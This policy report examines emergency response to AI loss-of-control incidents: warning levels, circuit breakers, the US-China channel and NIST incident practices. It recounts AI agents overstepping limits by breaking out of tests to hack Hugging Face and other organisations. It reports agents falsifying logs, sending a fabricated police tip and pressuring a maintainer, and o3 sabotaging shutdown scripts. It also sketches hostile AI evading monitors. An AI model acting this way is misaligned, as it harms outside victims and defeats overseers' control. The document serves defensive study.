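| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Whoever uses the levels, in industry or government | Seven warning signs, seen in experiments or in real use | In time if control slips gradually, perhaps too late at the highest levels |
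| Gruetzemacher | Automatic switches for accidents; officials of rising rank against a hostile system | Left to other researchers | Immediately for the switches; otherwise, after authorisation |

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Experts also don't agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control. Developers mostly monitor their own models, with little independent checking. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use, and anyone can change an open model unobserved. Firewalls and malware detection remain essential, but they may not be enough if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

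The proposed remedies include a shared definition, regular exercises, protection for whistleblowers and tracking of computing resources. Governments would also consider making incident reports compulsory. The list is useful, but a duty officer couldn't act on it during an emergency. A nuclear operator can look up an instrument reading to find the emergency class, whereas nobody has agreed on equivalent readings for AI.

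Tkeshelashvili and colleagues come closer to such a table. Their seven warning signs are:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that the operator doesn't share;
- manipulating people;
- deceiving them;
- resisting shutdown or correction;
- acquiring resources without permission;
- competently pursuing the wrong goal;
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time.

Palisade Research tested whether AI models resist shutdown, and OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions made sabotage rarer, but some models still sabotaged the script.

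The warning levels run from 0 to 5. At level 0 there are no signs, and at level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 requires a consistent pattern across several deployments. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed and harm is occurring on a large scale.

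Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they report that each of the seven signs has appeared in real deployments as well as in experiments. Under their definitions, that rules out level 1, so the world was at level 2 or higher in February 2026.

Above level 2, the definitions become harder to apply. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Concealment is listed under level 4, but it isn't clear whether one listed item is enough to reach that level, so analysts could classify the break-in as level 4 or as an isolated incident at level 2. A government that tied emergency powers to these levels would first have to settle that question and decide whose classification counts. It would also have to act early, because by level 4 the systems may already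 be in wide use and working faster than people can respond.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from hostile systems. In an accident, AI agents might react to one another faster than people can follow, and disconnecting them from each other ends the problem. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic switches that are quick to reset. American stock exchanges have one that pauses trading when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. If an AI circuit breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

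A hostile system adapts to countermeasures, so officials would use increasingly severe measures and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Gruetzemacher groups the measures into three classes. Class 0 affects at most a single data centre. Class 1 restricts infrastructure more widely, for example by shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network. Class 2 shuts down power or industrial production, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He would reserve Class 2 for when humanity was about to lose control permanently, and would require very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level.

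A hostile AI system that has been stopped might still have pieces of itself hidden on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when the restrictions end. Officials therefore need to eliminate the threat before they reconnect anything, and Gruetzemacher suggests first restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode".

His framework leaves out detection and verification, and it can't work without them. To choose between the two responses, officials have to know whether a system is hostile, but he describes accidents in which agents coordinate in ways that look hostile. Officials who mistake such an accident for an attack might keep networks down for weeks while they search for an enemy that doesn't exist. The opposite mistake would lead them to reset the switch and give a hostile system its network back.

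False alarms also limit what officials can automate. If a national circuit breaker tripped by mistake on one day in 1,000, it would interrupt the country's networks about once every three years. If real emergencies came once in 20 years, there would be about seven false alarms for each real emergency. People might tolerate 15-minute interruptions at that rate, but they would not tolerate equally frequent power cuts that stop dialysis machines. Gruetzemacher generally rules out automatic switches for Class 2.

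His most practical proposal is to make shutdowns less harmful by providing reserves of food and medicine and backup power. Leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown if one were needed. These preparations would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so the money would not be wasted if no AI system ever escapes.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An AI agent can cross a border in seconds, and the country it enters may take it for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how the US or China would assure the other that no attack was under way.

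The United States and China first tried to set up an emergency channel in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation at talks in Switzerland treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. That November, the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The idea of a channel came back in May 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments.

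In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents and, separately, a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

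Experts disagree about what would be likely to trigger a call between the two countries. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country could be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce more calls, many of them about minor events, while Chan's would produce a call only after serious harm had occurred.

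*When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a blog post that proposes an eight-step test for escalation, argues that governments have to escalate an incident early, while other countries can still help to contain it. Escalating early also has a diplomatic advantage, because a government that says it has lost control of an AI agent is more believable before the agent causes damage than after.

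Triolo also pointed out that each government must hear about an incident from its own companies before it can warn the other. China already requires companies to report cybersecurity incidents within hours. In the United States, the duty to report AI incidents comes mainly from state laws such as California's SB 53, so the US federal government might learn from China about a break-in by an American AI agent. Both governments would also need technical staff who can judge a report. Another Brookings researcher, Melanie Sisson, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

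Before the two presidents met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a direct channel through which the two countries could alert each other to serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). At the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump rejected "globalist" regulation in a speech at the wider summit (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The disagreement over regulation need not stop the channel, since two countries can warn each other of accidents without sharing rules for preventing them.

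Most other countries are no better prepared. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 comparison of 24 countries counted those with "relatively stable arrangements" as of 31 August. Sixteen had them for detecting and monitoring risks, but only about 40% had them for emergency response and recovery. Fourteen took part in international bodies and standards work, but only seven had arrangements for notifying other countries of risks and holding joint exercises. Six had arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

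These figures come from public information, so they may miss confidential plans. They also combine very different countries, 13 of them rich. The gap between monitoring and reporting is still a bad sign, because a warning that stays inside one ministry or company can't trigger anyone else's plan.

### Whether to put prevention or response first

Zhang and colleagues openly favour prevention, mainly because a severe loss of control may be irreversible. If people can never regain control, they will never reach the law's recovery phase. The paper compares the choice to fire safety and is more concerned with fire-resistant buildings than with fire escapes. Prevention is also easier because it happens while there is one model on one company's computers, rather than thousands of copies.

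The case for planning responses to AI incidents starts with the difficulty of predicting them before a model is released. Customers connect a model to tools and data that its developer has never seen. No test of the model before release would have caught the blank entries in the dose table, because they came in a later update. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life and that countries should build resilience against them. On this view, a government that puts all its resources into preventing a single catastrophe will be unprepared for frequent smaller accidents.

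How a government should divide its money between prevention and response depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose better response would save $500 million a year in ordinary incidents, while prevention, for the same price, would cut the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. Prevention would save an average of $100 billion a year if the catastrophe has a 1% chance each year, but only $1 million if the chance is one in ten million. The two options are equal at one in 20,000, and nobody has data that could show whether the true risk is higher or lower than that.

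How quickly control is lost also matters. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think that loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually. If so, smaller incidents would provide warnings, and handling them would better prepare people for a large one. In the escape scenario, an AI system improves itself so fast that nobody could contain any incident after the first visible one. Those who expect a sudden escape therefore have good reason to put prevention first.

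The World Internet Conference report recommends different measures for different kinds of harm. For frequent harms that spread quickly, it prioritizes prompt response and containment. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for tests and thresholds before deployment, and a way to roll the system back or shut it down. A government can apply this approach without knowing how likely the harm is, for example by requiring the strictest tests before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

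## The incidents of 2026 and the guidance that followed

In 2026 several developers learned from real incidents whether they would notice that their AI agents had broken into somebody else's computers, which a tabletop exercise can't show. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. In each, agents took unauthorised actions during training or tests, and about half reached an outside party. The executive thinks the true number is over 80.

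Many of the 2026 incidents were control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that it wasn't instructed to take and that breach its operator's limits. They tested emergency plans because somebody had to notice what the agent was doing, stop it and warn the people affected.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing two models on a set of 898 real software vulnerabilities. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking, to measure their full ability. According to Mondaq's *Your AI Vendor's Test Just Broke Containment* (2026), the models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, to get the answers. METR, which investigated the attack, concluded in August that the models had mainly been trying to learn how the scoring worked. In both accounts, nobody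 had told the models to attack the company.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. It moved to contain them and disclosed this publicly the next day.

OpenAI might have known about the attack sooner if it had counted the messages between its agents. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Isolated agents should exchange no messages, so the first message could have served as a trigger, like a critical limit in a meat plant. This is easier to see in hindsight, since someone would have had to think of counting messages beforehand.

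Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 actions, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Over three days, that averages about one every 15 seconds. If an engineer took 30 minutes to respond, about 120 more actions would occur in the meantime. An emergency plan for agents that act this quickly therefore has to let software stop them first and call people afterwards.

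Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI tools, but the tools' safeguards blocked the work, so they switched to a model running on their own machines. A security team can check for this problem in a drill by giving its AI tools the logs of an old attack.

### Breaches that came to light months later

Over the summer, Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. One model had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems. Two of the organisations Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the breaches until it contacted them.

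TechRadar reports that the test computers were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. OpenAI had a similar case with Irregular, a company that tests AI models. The test's made-up target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real website. SC Media reports that Irregular traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to one fault in one test scenario, fixed it and notified those affected.

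Three cases in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000. Monitoring software that caught all three but also flagged one in every 1,000 harmless runs would raise about 141 false alarms. That would be unacceptable for a switch that cuts off a country's networks, but it is acceptable in a laboratory, where restarting 141 harmless tests is easy. Developers can therefore let software stop test runs automatically, even if most of its alarms are false.

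In other cases, the people affected took longer to find out. An OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that administers Australia's public health insurance, on 18 June, and OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated tip on 18 July that went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

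The UK government's AI Security Institute also had an incident. In July it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs (8%) the agents took unauthorised actions in the real world, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so this rate does not show how often commercial products misbehave.

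| Incident | Began | What ended the delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July | 5 days |
| The same attack | 11 July | OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July | 9 days |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | July | The institute reported them on 4 August | At most 5 weeks |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Detection in late September | 72 days |
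| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI told the government on 10 September | 84 days |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | April, for the earliest tests | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | Up to 3 or 4 months |
| Three companies breached by Gemini | May | Google confirmed the breach | About 4 months |

The 72-day delay ended when someone detected the false tip, and the 84-day delay ended when OpenAI told the government. Better monitoring would shorten delays in detection, but a legal deadline would shorten only delays in reporting, since it usually runs from when a company learns of an incident.

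Long delays also destroy evidence because, according to TechRadar, companies typically keep logs for 90 days. An organisation that learns of a breach on day 84 has six days to save its logs, and one that learns after four months may have none left. Logs would not have helped much in Philadelphia, because police can act on a false tip within hours.

### Pauses and the terms for restarting

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. The pause covered training that prepares the latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained on 31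 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI halted work again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission, and OpenAI ended the run. By the 25th it had announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the wider pause to the chatbot incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

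Stopping everything was sensible while OpenAI didn't know which other agents might do the same. But its only condition for restarting was that it felt confident it had additional safeguards in place, and outsiders can't check that confidence. OpenAI could instead have named a test in advance that an independent evaluator could repeat, such as replaying the agent's recorded actions and showing that the new controls stop them.

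In September OpenAI also proposed that developers write safety cases, like those oil companies write for their platforms, before further frontier training. For example, a developer might claim that the agents in a training run can't affect anything outside the training environment, and support this with the network's settings and the results of testers' attempts to escape it.

Training poses a problem that an oil platform doesn't, because the model changes during the run. Evidence from the first week that the controls can contain the model may no longer be valid by the sixth, when the model is better at finding weaknesses. The safety case would need to set points at which the developer repeats the tests and stops training if a claim no longer holds. An independent reviewer would also have to assess the safety case.

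### "Super intelligence" and the new definitions

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) issued ten voluntary practices under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. Under an executive order, federal agencies now call AI "super intelligence" (SI) in their official messages and in documents other than statutes, according to ExecutiveGov. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the order's number as 14434. The term in the title therefore refers to AI in general, not only to machines far cleverer than people, which is what researchers usually mean by superintelligence.

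Agencies have also renamed their offices. NIST's AI centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA has a Super Intelligence Security Center. Statutes still use "artificial intelligence", so anyone comparing federal guidance with a law has to treat the two terms as equivalent.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards, which can be implicit, are those that define the task or ensure human oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The National Law Review lists some of the agencies' examples from outside computer security, including moving machinery in unauthorised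 ways, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments.

The American definition of a control incident does not require harm. The British agent that tried to plant malicious code would count even though the maintainer rejected it. The EU's AI Act requires actual harm for a serious incident, so a developer that follows the American definition will record many more events. The developer still has to decide what "significant" means, and an agent that opens one file outside its folder might or might not qualify.

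"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Suppose a hospital lets an agent manage drug orders. If a criminal hides an instruction in a referral letter that causes the agent to double a patient's dose, the event is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident. If the agent doubles the dose on its own to shorten hospital stays, the event is a control incident.

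The agencies have a good reason to separate attacks from control incidents. After an attack, investigators look for the attacker and the way in, while after a control incident they have to ask whether other copies of the model would do the same. But a patient who gets an overdose is harmed the same way in either case, and staff may need days to find out which kind of incident it was, so an emergency plan should start the same way for both.

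Some of the year's cases are hard to classify. In Irregular's test, the operator told a model to attack a named target, and the model attacked a real website of that name, which the operator had not meant. If the action counts as instructed, the incident falls outside the definition even though the model hacked an outsider's site.

### The ten practices

The agencies group the practices into five stages and base them on NIST's incident guide, SP 800-61. They wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but companies that use such agents can follow the practices too.

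The first two practices concern preparation. Operators should give each agent access only to what its task requires, discard each computing environment after one use, and let agents reach only approved network addresses through a monitored gateway. They should pay special attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup. If Anthropic's testing partner had worked on that assumption, it would have checked that the supposedly offline computers had no internet access.

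Organisations should also score the severity of incidents, hold drills, give outsiders a way to report problems and bring in independent auditors. Before a training run, test or release, they should assess the risks and start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied. This makes specific people responsible for the decision, but those people lose money while the run is paused.

For detection (practices 3 and 4), operators define what each agent may do and then monitor it at four levels: the model, the software that connects it to tools, the computer it runs on, and the network. They can also plant "canaries", decoys such as a fake password file. Agents have no reason to open these, so one that does has left its permitted area. Agents must have no access to the monitors or the logs, and people and AI systems should attack the monitors to find weaknesses. An agent's written output may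 also contain something designed to disable the software that reads it.

The response stage (practices 5 and 6) covers evidence and shutdown. Operators should keep the model's weights, saved intermediate versions, the test environment and time-stamped logs that nobody can alter. The logs should include actions the controls rejected, because an agent may have made many failed attempts before one succeeded. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, since a closely related model may share the same faults.

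Software should shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. The Vanguard USA adds that the agencies want shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. A developer would then treat a monitor that stops reporting as an alarm, as a nuclear operator would treat a gauge that stops working. Staff revoke every credential the agent obtained, rebuild the environment and look for anything the agent left behind, such as hidden code that would let it back in.

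Practice 7 covers recovery. Before restarting, the operator rebuilds from versions it has verified and checks that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown switches all work. It also shows that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did, and records who decided to restart and what risk remains. These steps are much easier to audit than OpenAI's promise to resume when it felt confident.

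The agencies also call for "training-safe recovery" after incidents during training, which means the recovery procedure must neither reward the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect next time. For example, if a developer penalises a model each time a monitor catches it breaking a rule, the model may learn either to stop breaking the rule or to evade the monitor, since both reduce the penalty. iXBT describes the practices as a checklist of existing methods with nothing fundamentally new. That is fair for most of them, but training-safe recovery is an exception, because ordinary computers do not learn from how they are repaired.

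The last three practices cover reporting, which should happen throughout an incident. Under practice 8, the developer notifies everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target, and shares timelines and transcripts with their response teams. Practice 9 covers legally required reports to government, after which companies may voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's centre. These reports should explain both what the agent broke into and why it acted as it did. Practice 10 is to inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

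The National Law Review's article, by a law firm, advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, so that the findings stay legally privileged. This protects a company in court, but also gives it a reason to withhold the lessons that practices 8 to 10 are meant to spread. The firm also warns that keeping so many records may conflict with privacy rules, and recommends settling that question before an incident.

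### NIST's plan for its general guide

The ten practices cover only agents that nobody instructed to misbehave. NIST is planning broader guidance, based on a 14 May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at the workshop, divides AI incidents into two categories. In the first, an attacker compromises an AI system, for example by stealing the model or poisoning its data. In the second, the AI system causes harm through misuse or malfunction, for example when a criminal uses it to help build a weapon or when it invents facts.

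NIST's report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, applies this division to SP 800-61. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. The hospital would use Part A if a criminal altered the dosing assistant's tables, but it would need Part B if the vendor's export error left 12 entries blank.

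Part B is the less certain of the two, but it would probably cover more incidents, because nearly all the public cases that In-Q-Tel helped analyse were unintentional. The report sets no deadline for either part.

Participants also explained that the existing guide falls short because disconnecting one infected computer, a standard response to an intrusion, may not stop an agent that holds keys to a dozen online services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants wanted responders to contain an agent by revoking its permissions wherever it is running. Responders would stop the hospital's ordering agent on every ward at once by withdrawing its permission to place orders.

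Vendors, cloud companies and resellers often control the records that investigators need. Participants therefore recommended contracts that allow audits and require these companies to notify customers and keep evidence. NIST also plans to look at its guides to logging and information sharing, and to set up a community that would exchange lessons and rehearse responses to agent failures.

### Whom the practices protect

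TechRadar's columnist praises the agencies for applying established incident methods to a new kind of failure but objects that they wrote the guidance for laboratories. Neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia was training or testing the agent that broke into it. The practices call for a laboratory to cancel credentials it controls, which leaves victims to find and cancel their own. The four levels of monitoring also omit accounts and access tokens, which an agent uses to act once it is inside another organisation's systems.

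The columnist recommends ten practices for companies that use agents, such as giving each agent its own short-lived credentials, keeping logs where the agent can't reach them, and making sure a laboratory knows whom to contact. Mitiga may gain if companies follow such advice, but it is sound for a hospital that runs agents. It would have helped Services Australia less, because an organisation can't issue credentials to an intruder. Such an organisation mainly needs ordinary protection against hackers and a prompt call from the developer.

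The agencies' practices cover the call but cannot compel it, because they are voluntary. The law firm expects them to become a benchmark anyway, through contracts, insurers' questionnaires and lawsuits over whether a developer acted reasonably. That gives developers some reason to comply, but a lawsuit comes after the damage and requires a victim who knows what happened, and two of the organisations in Anthropic's disclosure did not know they had been victims.

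There is also a case for starting with voluntary practices. The agencies published theirs three months after the Hugging Face attack, much sooner than they could have produced a formal standard. A company may also report a near miss more readily if the report can't lead to a fine. In American aviation, pilots' reports go to NASA rather than the regulator for the same reason. CAISI is not a regulator either, but it is less neutral than NASA. Its mandate includes serving as the industry's main contact in government and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An Australian official might reasonably doubt that it would pass on a report that embarrassed an American company.

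Eurasia Review proposes a common international format for near-miss reports, covering the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Experts seem to want something similar. More than 20 leaders and specialists consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked sharing information and incidents second in importance among measures for AI security, and response plans and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work at Irregular, which could profit from some of its recommendations, though RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

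Two bills in Congress would go beyond voluntary reports. The first, in the Senate, would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. This rule would help the Pentagon but not a foreign health agency or a small software company. The second, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in September, would create a five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. Like the board that investigates air crashes, it would have no regulatory powers.
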